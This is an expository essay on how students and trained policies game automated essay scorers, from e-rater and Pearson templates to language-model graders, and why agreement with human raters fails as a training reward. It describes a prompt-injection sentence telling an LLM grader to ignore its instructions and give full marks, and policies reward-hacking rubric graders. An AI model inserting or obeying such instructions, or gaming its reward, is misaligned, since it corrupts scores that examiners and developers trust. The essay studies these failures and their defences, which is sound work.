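In ETS's evaluation of GRE essays from 2006 and 2007, the largest group difference was in issue essays by candidates from China, which e-rater scored up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did. E-rater scored argument essays by African American candidates up to 0.18 standard deviations lower than human raters did. ETS's limit for the difference in any group was 0.10 standard deviations.

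A later ETS study by Ramineni, Williamson and Weng used essays from 2009 and 2010. The table gives some of its results for the issue task, taken from Wendler and Bridgeman's collection.

| Group | Average human score | Average e-rater score | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested in China | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| Tested in India | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Tested in Taiwan | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
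| African American | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| White | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |

E-rater scored essays from China nearly half a point higher than human raters did on the six-point scale. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali found a gap of the same size in a separate sample. They suggested that coaching schools in mainland China encourage students to memorise large chunks of generic, grammatical text. Human raters are trained to give lower scores to off-topic text, but e-rater could not detect it. Taiwan shares a language with the mainland and had no such gap, so they thought the cause was cultural rather than linguistic.

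They also pointed out that the gap was smaller on the argument task, where memorised text should be harder to fit in. But Bejar and colleagues found more shell language in argument essays, which weakens this evidence. Both findings could be right if candidates memorise general opinions for one task and stock phrases of criticism for the other, but then the smaller gap would no longer clearly support memorisation.

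Ramineni, Williamson and Weng found that the Chinese issue essays were longer than average, with more discourse elements and rarer words, but also with more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics. Five expert raters then rescored 403 essays from the groups of concern, chosen because e-rater's scores differed most from the original raters'. The researchers concluded that e-rater penalised language errors too lightly, overvalued length and occasionally undervalued content. Barkaoui and Woodworth, reviewing a 2018 publication by Ramineni and Williamson, report much the same conclusion, but they say e-rater overvalued organisation and development rather than length, though those two features together nearly add up to word count.

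The experts also seemed to apply conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. A rater may decide that an essay whose errors obscure its meaning cannot earn more than a 3, however long it is. In a weighted sum, enough extra length can always make up for the errors.

Both explanations could be true, since a candidate with weak English can use memorised passages to write a long essay, and the errors could come from the sentences in between. Leniency about errors is unlikely to be a sufficient explanation, because it would probably raise Taiwan's scores too. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to compare essays of the same length by candidates from China, with and without memorised text.

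There is less evidence about the African American candidates. Human raters may have given them credit for reasoning that e-rater does not measure, which would explain why the gap was larger on the argument task than on the issue task.

### Flags and the check score

ETS responded partly by trying to keep unusual essays away from e-rater. An essay flagged for repetition goes to human raters without an e-rater score, according to Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014). Other flags mark essays that are irrelevant, have an unsuitable length or contain too many problems. On the GRE, the flags caught more than 90% of the responses that human raters had scored 0, while sending only about 1% of issue essays and 3% of argument essays for a second human reading.

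However, that catch rate covers only worthless responses with a score of zero. It doesn't show whether the flags would catch a padded essay that deserves a 3 and gets a 4 from e-rater. *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty* (Zhang, Chen and Ruan, 2016) found that some flags were more consistent than others at picking out responses that e-rater was likely to score differently from a human rater.

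To counter memorised text, ETS introduced software that compares each GRE essay with those of other examinees and finds very similar passages. ETS also rewrote the prompts. Instead of simply critiquing an argument, candidates might have to identify its unstated assumptions or say what evidence they would need to evaluate it.

The most important safeguard was the check-score rule, under which e-rater only checks a human score. If a rater gives a 4 and e-rater gives 4.4, the mark is 4. If e-rater gives 4.6, the gap is more than half a point, so a second person reads the essay and the mark is the average of the two human scores. ETS had considered allowing a gap of a full point, as it did between two human raters, but chose half a point because no group showed a worrying difference at that threshold.

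The rule eliminated much of the potential saving in human readings. ETS expected to need a second human rater for 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays, so a candidate's two essays would take an average of 2.88 human readings instead of four, a reduction of 28%. At the GRE's 2012 volume, that would still save more than 700,000 readings a year.

In 2004, Bridgeman tested the accuracy of this approach on 5,950 people who took the GRE writing test twice. He used the score from one sitting, based on at least four human ratings, as the target, and checked how closely different ways of scoring the other sitting came to it.

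| Scoring of each essay | Within half a point of target | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| One human | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One human, checked by e-rater | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Two humans | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One human and e-rater, combined | 77.7% | 94.2% |

The check recovered about 70% of the accuracy that a second human adds. Combining e-rater's score with one person's recovered more and would have been cheaper. ETS still chose the check score, because average accuracy over all candidates can improve even when the method misjudges one group of them.

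The check-score rule largely fixed that problem, because an inflated e-rater score could no longer enter the mark, but padding could still help. Suppose an essay deserves a 3 and padding raises its e-rater score from 3 to 4. If the human rater mistakenly gives it a 4, the scores match, so no second person reads the essay and the error stands. If the rater correctly gives it a 3, a second person reads it, and the mark stays at 3 if they agree. Where e-rater's score counts towards the mark, as on TOEFL and, by 2020, the GRE, part of the inflation enters the mark again.

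### Templates in Pearson's English test

The best evidence that real candidates try to fool scoring software comes from the Pearson Test of English (PTE), which Pearson scores automatically. In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) described how low-skilled candidates memorise templates, which are essays with gaps for words from the prompt. One example they found online has more than 200 words and only a handful of gaps. It includes a line about a "colossal upsurge" in the number of people who believe something, followed by claims of benefits that would suit almost any topic. Forums, influencers and test-preparation companies advertise templates as a sure way to a high score.

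Pearson's detector compares an essay with a list of known templates, which are broken into smaller pieces so that it can also detect essays that mix several. It counts the words that match neither a template nor the prompt, and a random forest uses those counts to classify whether the essay relies heavily on memorised text. Samant and colleagues trained it on 213 responses and tested it on another 106. It flagged 32 (58%) of the 55 test essays that experts had labelled as heavily templated, and none of the other 51. With only 32 flags, the true share of false alarms among flagged essays could still be several per cent.

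People also find it difficult to identify templated text. In a separate exercise, two readings of 4,000 responses agreed on whether an essay contained it 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.45. A rater who sees a template for the first time often gives the candidate the benefit of the doubt, and recognises it only after seeing nearly the same words several times. If human readers are the safeguard against memorised text, the first candidates to use a new template may therefore go undetected.

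After Pearson introduced the detector, the share of essays it flagged fell steadily. The researchers read recent essays and looked at social media, and found that candidates had switched to new templates rather than giving them up. Forum users wrote that the "algorithm had changed". Each time Pearson updated the detector, the share rose sharply, then fell again as the news spread. Pearson withheld the percentages, so the size of the problem is unknown.

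### Keywords in school software

In September 2020 several news outlets reported that American pupils were getting perfect marks on short-answer questions by typing lists of keywords into Edgenuity, an online teaching platform that more than 20,000 schools were using. Dana Simmons, a history professor at the University of California, had seen her child get 50 out of 100. The Independent reported that she and her child then found, by trial and error, that two full sentences followed by a jumble of relevant terms earned 100% on every assignment.

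The story comes from a few families, but Edgenuity's own website made it credible. Edgenuity stated there that answers to certain questions got 0% if they contained no keywords and 100% if they contained at least one, according to Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams*. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* reported that other pupils got full marks by copying the question into the answer box, but that short answers were only a small part of the work. The company said its algorithm was not meant to "supplant" grading by teachers (Curmudgucation, 2020).

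Counting keywords is much cruder than what e-rater does, so the case is weak evidence of how well the same trick would work in a large examination. But it does counter the old objection that only experts can fool a scoring program. A parent and a child did it in about a week because they saw a mark after every attempt and could try again.

### Effects on teaching

Researchers call the effect of a test on teaching "washback". Bejar cited Koretz and Hamilton's finding that teachers adapt their lessons to what they think an assessment values. Lessons will therefore probably change if a scorer rewards length and rare words. NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* warned that the money saved on readers would turn into new costs for students and teachers. Herrington and Moran, whose work NCTE summarised, argued that machine scoring may teach students that the surface of their writing matters more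 than its content. Both sources argued about likely effects without measuring what teachers did.

The Chinese GRE essays are a reason to be cautious about blaming the software. ETS first found the gap of 0.60 in essays from 2006 and 2007, when two people scored each essay. If coaching schools were teaching memorised passages then, they were preparing students for human raters. The gap was 0.68 in 2009 and 2010, when e-rater was checking the human scores, but ETS was using a newer version of the program. The small rise is therefore not good evidence that coaches had begun preparing students for e-rater.

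Advice to PTE candidates has changed in response to the scorer. Samant and colleagues wrote that online videos increasingly tell candidates that a template alone is not enough, and that to get full credit they must write about the prompt, put more than single words into the gaps and avoid mistakes in what they add. Pearson's researchers found this encouraging, though they did not count the videos or test whether candidates' English improved. Following this advice also helps candidates avoid detection, since every word of their own makes an essay look less like a template. But it requires them to write more English without help, which is closer to what the test is supposed to measure.

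## Neural and language-model essay scorers

The tricks that worked on e-rater exploited a short, published list of features. Newer scorers take in the whole text instead of relying on such a list. Developers either train them on essays that people have scored or give them the scoring guide and ask for a mark. A trained scorer could still learn the same shortcuts from raters' marks on ordinary essays, even if no one built them in, so replacing e-rater's crude features may not be enough to stop padding and nonsense from earning high scores.

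### Scoring without a list of features

A neural network is a long formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. To train one as an essay scorer, developers convert each word of an essay into a list of numbers and run the lists through the network, which outputs a predicted score. They compare this with the human score, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the training essays, the predictions come close to the raters' scores. Many developers start from a network such as BERT, which Google had already trained to fill in missing words in a large body of text.

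The network isn't programmed to count words or look for a conclusion, but it can still learn to rely on length because longer essays have higher marks in the training set.

A large language model can score an essay without being trained on scored essays. The developer gives it the scoring guide, the exam question and the student's essay, tells it to return a score, and often adds a few marked essays as examples. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a setup in which models received a good, an average and a bad essay as examples and marked content, structure, language norms and style separately. In a preliminary test, Meta's Llama 3.3 agreed with the human marks better than the other models on all four criteria. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the mark made no major difference.

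Developers can also combine the two methods. A language model answers narrow questions about the essay, and a regression fitted to human scores weights the answers.

### Tests of neural scorers in 2020

*Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) tested five scorers on 2,600 student answers from the Hewlett essay data and on spoiled versions of them. In some versions, the researchers added song lyrics, politicians' speeches, Wikipedia sentences, true facts, falsehoods or repeated sentences. In others, they deleted the opening, the ending or random lines, broke the grammar, swapped words for ill-fitting synonyms, or shuffled the sentences. The additions and deletions came to as much as a quarter of an answer's length. The scorers were EASE, the feature-based engine from edX that Perelman had tried, and four neural scorers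 from recent research.

According to the paper's abstract, the scorers were largely insensitive to such changes, and unrelated content raised scores on average. The detailed results are more mixed. EASE gave higher scores to about 80% of the altered answers. LSTM-MoT, a network that processes the words in order and averages its results over the whole text, lowered the scores of 91% of the answers with added text, by an average of 27% of the score range. Memory-Nets, which compares an answer with stored examples at each grade, raised about half the scores and lowered the other half, both by large amounts. When Kabra and colleagues put two sentences about aerobic exercise into an answer about the mood of a memoir, Memory-Nets raised its score from 2 to 3 out of 4.

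LSTM-MoT's developers had reported a QWK only 5.6% higher than EASE's, so the two scorers had similar agreement with human raters on ordinary essays. But they responded to spoiled essays in nearly opposite ways, which nobody could have learned from the agreement figures.

Kabra and colleagues surveyed 200 participants to see how people would mark the altered answers. Some saw the original answer with its score and marked only the altered version, while others marked both.

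| Change to the answer | Participants who gave a lower mark | Average fall in the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics added | 92% | 33% |
| Grammar broken | 91% | 40% |
| Falsehoods added | 80% | 24% |
| Sentences repeated | 72% | 16% |
| Sentences shuffled | 69% | 24% |

The paper says that every participant marked the altered answers lower, but its table shows between 3% and 15% marking them higher. Exam raters would probably object less than the participants did, because a rater sees only one version and the participants could compare both. Even so, for each kind of damage, most participants lowered their marks. EASE, SkipFlow and Memory-Nets raised more than half of the scores after the changes to grammar, word choice or sentence order.

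Kabra and colleagues also ran BABEL essays through all five scorers. The next table shows the reported scores, converted to a share of the marks available above the minimum and averaged over the eight prompts.

| Scorer | Method | Average for BABEL essays |
|---|---|---|
| SkipFlow | Neural, with a measure of how the text hangs together | 34% |
| LSTM-MoT | Neural, averaging over the words in order | 45% |
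| EASE | Weighted features | 65% |
| Memory-Nets | Neural, comparing with stored examples | 81% |
| BERT-based scorer | Pre-trained network plus weighted features | 92% |

These essays all deserved a zero. The paper says that almost all the scorers gave them at least 60%, but only three scorers averaged that high, though the worst result is striking. The developers of the BERT-based scorer had used off-topic essays and essays with shuffled paragraphs to make it resist trickery. Neither precaution covered BABEL's essays, which contain words from the prompt and have no proper order to disturb. ETS's detector has the same limitation, since it learned to recognise nonsense from only one source. When Kabra and colleagues trained the scorers on altered answers with suitably reduced marks, the results improved only slightly.

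Short answers were even easier to fake. In *Don't take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) generated 25,000 bogus answers to the ten questions from the Hewlett short-answer contest. One question asked how pandas resemble koalas and how both differ from pythons. The fakes ranged from random letters to lists of relevant nouns, correct answers with their words shuffled, and fluent text from GPT-2, an early language model. They tested an older type of scorer, which used short sequences of letters and words, and a neural network.

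| Scorer | QWK on real answers | Fakes scored zero |
|---|---|---|
| Letter and word sequences | 0.67 | 77% |
| Neural network | 0.77 | 53% |

In tests by Ding and colleagues, the scorer that agreed better with people was easier to fool. On one question, the older scorer gave credit to more than 90% of the strings of random letters, including the one in the paper's title. That string contains "kg", which often appeared in correct answers because the question involved weights or similar terms. The neural network did equally badly on a different question. The researchers did not ask people to mark the fakes, but a teacher would presumably reject random letters, though a generous one might give a shuffled correct answer some credit for containing the right words.

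The defences against fake answers also affected real ones. The older scorer used letter sequences, which let it give credit for misspellings such as "bambboo". When Ding and colleagues removed these sequences and single words from its features, it rejected nearly all of most kinds of fake but did worse on real answers. A filter for non-words would also have caught 3.6% of real students. Training on shuffled answers gave the best balance between rejecting fakes and scoring real answers, though some fakes still got through.

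### How well language models agree with raters

Much of the recent evidence comes from old data. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis, collected 890 QWK results for language models, all on the same ten short-answer questions that Ding and colleagues used. Because the results share these questions, they amount to fewer than 890 independent pieces of evidence. The students' answers have also been on the web for years, so some of the models may have been trained on them.

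*Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with e-rater on essays from three ETS tests. On 569 GRE essays, e-rater's QWK with human ratings was 0.88 and GPT-4's was 0.76. GPT-4's result was above ETS's minimum of 0.70 for the GRE. E-rater also led by more than 0.1 on Praxis, ETS's test for prospective teachers. E-rater had an advantage because ETS fits it to scores from ETS's own raters. OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-4, so the gap may have changed.

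GPT-4's scores were bunched towards the middle. When a human rater gave a GRE essay a 1, 2 or 3, GPT-4's median score was a point higher, and when the rater gave a 6, it was a point lower. Its median scores therefore ranged only from 2 to 5, and weak essays typically gained a point without any gaming. ETS could stretch these scores, as it does e-rater's, but essays that GPT-4 scored the same would still be tied, even if human raters had given one a 3 and the other a 4.

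E-rater also compressed the scale on TOEFL, where its median score was a point too high for essays that people scored 1 or 2 and a point too low for essays they scored 5. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern but matched the raters better on essays they scored 2. Each program's scores contained some information that the other's didn't, which is a reason to combine them.

Agreement also varies with the model, the prompt (the instructions given to the model) and the institution, according to *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026). A university would therefore have to repeat the comparison on its own students' work, even if results elsewhere were good, and probably again whenever it changed the model.

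Overall agreement also doesn't show whether language models treat groups of writers differently. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) cite Yamashita (2025) as evidence of demographic bias in language models' ratings, but they also cite studies in which the ratings held up under detailed statistical checks. In *On the representation of racial and ethnic subgroups in AI-generated texts*, a study using GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) at ETS found that language models struggled to infer a writer's race from writing samples. This is only mildly reassuring, because a scorer can treat a group differently without identifying it, as e-rater did with candidates from China. Adding machine-generated essays to a scorer's training data could still help reduce its bias.

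### Padding, stock phrases and hidden instructions

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reports the most favourable results for language-model scorers. Walsh and Ivan work for Acuity Insights, a company whose test asks students how they would handle difficult situations, such as a quarrel between the leaders of a group project. Their scorer combines the two methods described earlier. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series check an answer for particular behaviour, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, and a regression converts these findings into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 real answers and rescored them.

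| Version of the answer | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 |
| Sentence added to name the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| Restatement of the situation added | 96 | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence added about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 |
| Matched with another question on the same skill | 54 | 2.38 |
| Matched with a question on a different skill | 54 | 1.69 |

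Plain padding did not change scores, and repetition lowered them by 0.29 of a point. In a 2025 study cited by Walsh and Ivan, Ravindran and Choi found that the same trick raised scores by 0.93 of a point on a 1-to-6 scale when the scorer was a neural network trained on human scores. The two studies used different tests, so the change of scorer may not explain all of this large difference.

The new scorer also handled damaged text well. Its scores barely changed when Walsh and Ivan randomly altered each character with a probability of 30%, which leaves a sentence almost unreadable to a person. At 50%, where the text was close to a random string, the average score fell to 1.70. This is a clear improvement on the scorers that gave marks for "nswvtnvakgxpm".

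Subtler tricks still worked to some extent. Adding one memorised sentence, which promised to approach the situation in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", raised the score by 0.17 of a point. Walsh and Ivan called the effect very small and noted that the sentence is somewhat relevant. But they did not test the combined effect of several such sentences, which a candidate could also memorise.

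The off-topic results are only partly reassuring. Answers about the right skill but the wrong situation kept about two-thirds of the marks they had earned above the minimum. A general answer about collaboration may deserve some credit on another collaboration question, but the result suggests that a student could do fairly well by memorising a strong answer for each skill, as PTE candidates do with templates. Even among answers about a different skill, only 35% received the lowest score.

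Walsh and Ivan designed their scoring to ignore writing quality, so long words are an easier problem for them than for an essay examination. When they had another model rewrite the answers at different reading levels, the average score still rose from 2.89 for the simplest versions to 3.22 for the most complex. The simpler versions were shorter, so some may have lost content. The study also tested only one scorer, on answers of about 54 words, so the results may not apply to a 500-word essay that a model marks directly for style and argument.

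Language models are also vulnerable in a way e-rater was not, because they can follow instructions written in the essay itself. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested this by adding a sentence to the end of each essay telling the model to disregard its grading instructions and award the highest score. With a simple set of instructions and no protection, an instruction-tuned language model scored the altered essays an average of 6.43 points higher on a 27-point scale. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16.

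A student needs no writing skill to copy such a sentence into an essay, and does not have to lengthen the essay or memorise a template. One fairly simple defence is to put markers around the essay and tell the model not to treat anything between them as an instruction. Another is to screen essays for commands before scoring them. The trick is most dangerous when no person reads the essay, because a reader would notice the sentence at once.

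### Whether the scoring guide controls the score

Huang and colleagues tested whether a model given a scoring guide that lists grammar, vocabulary and relevance judges each one. They used 25 open models from families such as Llama, Gemma and Mistral, and 75 answers from BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of English for university students.

The researchers had Llama 3.3 rewrite good answers to be worse on only one criterion, for example with bad grammar but the same vocabulary and meaning. Two trained raters checked the results. The researchers then recorded the numbers inside each scoring model as it processed the good and bad versions, and used the average difference between the two sets of numbers as the model's "direction" for that criterion. In the two longer writing tasks, the criteria had partly separate directions, so the models contained information that distinguished bad grammar from poor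 vocabulary.

The researchers then used a technique called steering, in which they pushed a model's internal numbers along one of these directions while it scored a spoiled answer. If grammar had its own influence on the score, a push along the grammar direction should have helped an answer with bad grammar much more than a push along the vocabulary direction. The matching push's advantage was only about 2% of the total effect, and it was not detectable in any of the ten comparisons the researchers could test. The same was true of the seven models that agreed best with human raters, with correlations of at least 0.6.

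This resembles the halo effect among human raters, and it means that a model can return plausible marks for six criteria without assessing each one separately. The finding may not apply to the strongest scorers, because the models tested had at most about 10 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial systems, and none had been further trained to follow instructions. Huang and colleagues chose them as a baseline for later comparisons.

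### Essays written by machines

Students can now get a fluent essay from a chatbot, which undermines the assumption that good grammar and organisation usually come with good reasoning. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) had several language models write GRE essays, then compared human raters' scores with e-rater's, which tended to be higher. Human raters gave the lowest mark to 32% of the essays by an early version of Llama, while e-rater gave 44% of them a 4. The newer commercial models' essays scored better with both, but the human raters still found them shallow in meaning, despite their nearly faultless language.

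In *AI-assisted Writing*, an ETS post about the study, Hao (2026) argued that generative AI had changed the assumptions behind e-rater and that the result did not show a flaw in the program. This is a fair account of why the scores were too high, but the link between good language and good reasoning had already failed in the experts' essays of 2001 and in the essays BABEL generated. With chatbots, any student can now easily produce an essay that makes sense but in which that link fails, at least outside a supervised examination.

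The study tested e-rater, so it does not show whether a language model would also overrate machine-written essays. A language model can respond to an essay's meaning, so it might give a thin argument a lower score, but it might equally favour prose like its own. To find out, researchers would need to have people and language models mark the same machine-written and student essays, with the quality of the reasoning matched between the two kinds of essay.

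### Automated scoring in use in 2026

Testing agencies have not switched to chatbots for scoring essays. ETS still uses e-rater on the GRE, and Hao describes automated scoring as an important part of large-scale writing assessment. He wants the advisory flags to cover machine-written essays too, where the rules forbid them. ETS's research found that software could identify such essays accurately, but Hao warned that developers would have to keep updating it as new models appeared. He also wants future scorers to give more weight to evidence, reasoning and depth of analysis. ETS's reviewers made a similar recommendation for content and organisation in 2009.

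Badola and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that modern essay scorers typically use neural networks such as BERT, alone or as part of a larger system. These trained scorers resemble those Kabra and colleagues tested, although the models and training methods have improved since 2020. Kabra and colleagues also reported that, by 2020, software was scoring most essays in Utah and Ohio schools without a person checking them.

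The Duolingo English Test, which people take online to prove their English to universities and employers, uses language models but limits how they can affect the score. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers divide writing ability into several parts, and a language model's rating can count only towards the part it is meant to measure. The developers can then work out how much each part contributed to a score. Huang and colleagues quote a 2026 report on the test, which says that scoring essays directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability". Dividing up the score limits how far one bad rating can raise the total, though the language model could still misjudge the part it rates.

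## Why agreement with raters does not carry over to a training reward

An agreement figure measures how closely a scorer matches human raters on essays like those in the comparison. ETS could learn something from its figures because each year's GRE candidates write much like the previous year's. Developers who train a policy on a rubric grader's scores can learn less from the grader's agreement figure, because training changes how the policy writes.

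### Choosing among ordinary essays

Suppose that a machine's score M is the sum of an essay's quality Q and an irrelevant part B, such as the effect of padding:

M = Q + B

Suppose also that Q and B are independent and normally distributed, with means of 0 and variances of 1 and 0.5. M then has a variance of 1.5 and correlates with Q at 1 ÷ √1.5, or about 0.82. ETS reported the same figure for e-rater and a human rater on GRE issue essays.

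The expected quality of an essay with a given score is

expected Q = M × variance of Q ÷ (variance of Q + variance of B)

which here is two-thirds of M. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived a general version of this formula at OpenAI.

Suppose we take 16 ordinary essays and keep the one with the highest M. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and M has a standard deviation of 1.22. The chosen essay's M therefore averages 2.16, and its Q averages 1.44. A perfect judge of quality would choose essays with an average Q of 1.77, so selecting by M achieves 82% of the possible gain. Developers call this method best-of-n sampling when a language model writes the n answers and a grader picks one.

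In this model, choosing from more essays always helps. The highest-scoring of 1,000 essays has an average quality of 2.65. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves a more general result about Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If quality and the irrelevant part of the score are both normally distributed and quality varies more, selecting for a high sum of the two improves quality even when they are negatively correlated.

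The machine is worse at telling apart the essays it scores highest. In the example, M and Q correlate at 0.82 overall, but at 0.50 among the top tenth of essays by machine score and at 0.40 among the top hundredth. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that this correlation eventually falls to zero, though extremely slowly.

Experiments with reward models, networks trained to predict which answers people prefer, also suggest that mild selection is fairly safe. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models, mainly on how often they picked the one correct answer out of four. They then had each reward model choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. Average results on the two tasks correlated at 0.87.

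### Writing for the score

A writer who can change B directly, however, can raise M without improving Q. Suppose that every 100 words of padding add 0.5 to B and leave Q unchanged. An average essay with 1,000 words of padding then has an M of 5, more than twice that of the best-of-16 winner, but its quality is still 0. Another 1,000 words raise M to 10. Real scales cap the score, but an essay that reaches the top mark of 6 through padding still gains nothing from a better argument.

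The validation sample would never have revealed this. B has a standard deviation of 0.71 among ordinary essays, so no sample would contain an essay with a B of 5, which is seven standard deviations from the mean. The correlation of 0.82 is still correct for the essays in the sample.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formally defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was for the starting policy. One example is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. When all the cars drive as people usually do, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a proxy for short commutes. Training on speed broke that correlation and made commutes longer than before.

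A scorer that agrees with human raters on some writers' essays can disagree with them on a new writer's, even if that writer was not trained on its scores. *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024), the ETS study discussed earlier, collected 200 essays from each of ten language models. E-rater's average score was higher than the human raters' by 0.30 of a point for Google's Gemini, 0.65 for GPT-4o and 2.22 for the early Llama model.

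Malik and colleagues also found that accuracy was a weaker guide to how well a reward model worked for training than for choosing answers. They used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reward models built from a different line of models than the policy often failed to improve it, even if they had scored very well on the accuracy test. Among better-matched reward models, those with accuracy scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. They concluded that accuracy is necessary for a good training reward but not sufficient.

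Another reason, besides gaming, is that training needs differences between scores, and a grader can rank a policy's answers correctly while giving them almost the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is optimal for best-of-n sampling but can do worse in training than a less accurate one. Tightly bunched scores, like those GPT-4 gave GRE essays, would therefore be a weakness in a reward.

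### One failure in a thousand

B has so far varied smoothly, but a scorer can also fail completely on a rare kind of text, as e-rater did on BABEL's essays. Suppose that human and machine scores have the same mean, variances of 1 and a QWK of 0.75. The average squared difference is then 0.5, because QWK compares it with the sum of the two variances, which is 2. Now suppose that one essay in 1,000 gets a 6 from the machine and a 1 from human raters. Its squared difference of 25 adds about 0.025 to the average:

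QWK = 1 − 0.525 ÷ 2 = 0.74

Pushing the figure below ETS's minimum of 0.70 would take between four and five such essays in every thousand. A validation sample of 500 essays would probably contain none.

Selection by machine score is much more sensitive to the failure. In the M = Q + B model, suppose one essay in 1,000 is nonsense, with a quality of −2.5 and a machine score higher than any ordinary essay's. Whenever the candidates include such an essay, it will be the one selected.

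| Essays to choose from | Chance that at least one is nonsense | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 1.38 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.61 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | −2.50 |

The winner's machine score rises all the way down the table. Its quality rises at first and then collapses.

Training can also make the failure more common. If each round doubles the odds that the policy writes this kind of nonsense, the nonsense grows from one answer in 1,000 to about half in ten rounds. If the grader gives it a 6 and people give it a 1, as in the QWK example, the grader's QWK on the policy's answers is by then about −0.23, even though the grader hasn't changed.

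Gao and colleagues pointed out that if a reward model's only error were independent normal noise, true quality would keep rising with its score. In their experiments, quality rose and then fell, and they attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

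*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out which errors are dangerous under heavy selection. If errors are independent of quality and huge ones are very rare, as in a normal distribution, raising the score threshold keeps selecting better answers. If huge errors are common enough, answers above a very high threshold are only average in quality, because most got there through a huge error. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models and found them consistent with the safer case, but they thought errors and quality were probably not independent in practice.

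### Bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a rubric grader with a similar sum:

grader's score = true reward + bias + noise

The bias depends on the answer's content, such as self-praise, while the noise is random. In this account, reward hacking is a rise in the average bias while the average true reward stays level or falls, as happens with the padded essay.

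B in the simpler model could be either bias or noise. The difference doesn't matter for best-of-16 selection, where both can mislead the choice, but it matters a great deal in training because a policy cannot learn to produce random errors. Developers can also reduce noise by averaging several scores for each answer. If B were entirely noise, averaging four scores would cut its variance from 0.5 to 0.125 and raise the correlation with quality to 0.94. If B were entirely bias, averaging would change nothing and the policy could learn to raise B. Agreement from a single scoring is 0.82 in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether a reward is fairly safe or easy to game.

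The formula used by Wang and colleagues also allows bias (B) and quality (Q) to be correlated, as length and quality are in real essays. If B and Q correlated at 0.5 among ordinary essays, the score M would correlate with Q at 0.91 instead of 0.82. The scorer would look more accurate, but padding would raise its scores just as easily.

### Examinees and policies

A policy in training is more likely than an examinee to game its grader, for several reasons. The first is that it gets more detailed feedback. ETS reports a single score for the whole GRE writing section, so a candidate cannot tell which sentence helped. A policy gets a score for every answer, as did the family that gamed Edgenuity's keyword scorer.

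Training also involves far more attempts than an exam does. A run of 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight answers per question, produces 256,000 scored answers. If the grader fails on one answer in 1,000, it will fail about 256 times even before training makes the failure more common. Each high score makes similar answers more likely, so the failure can spread without anyone intending it. Most examinees don't try to fool the scorer, and those who do must learn the trick and use it within a time limit. Training applies the same update rule to every answer, whether or not its score is deserved.

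A coaching company is probably the closest human counterpart to a policy, because it pools the experience of many candidates and changes its templates when the scoring changes, as happened with Pearson's English test. But coaches work from occasional results and rumours, while a policy's training uses the scores themselves.

Finally, a policy usually has no human second reader, and a rubric grader often supplies the whole reward. Under the GRE's check-score rule, an inflated e-rater score could not enter the mark. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) later argued for combining human and machine scores on the GRE, which lets some of the inflation through but keeps a person's judgement in every mark. A wrong reward also has a more lasting effect than a wrong examination score, which affects one candidate, because it changes the policy and therefore its later answers.

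### What a rubric grader can do that e-rater could not

The comparison with e-rater is unfair to rubric graders in some ways. A language model can respond to the meaning of an answer, and the scorer that Walsh and Ivan tested gave no extra marks for plain padding. B is therefore smaller and harder to raise for rubric graders, but it is not zero, since a memorised sentence still helped a little and hidden instructions worked on an unprotected grader.

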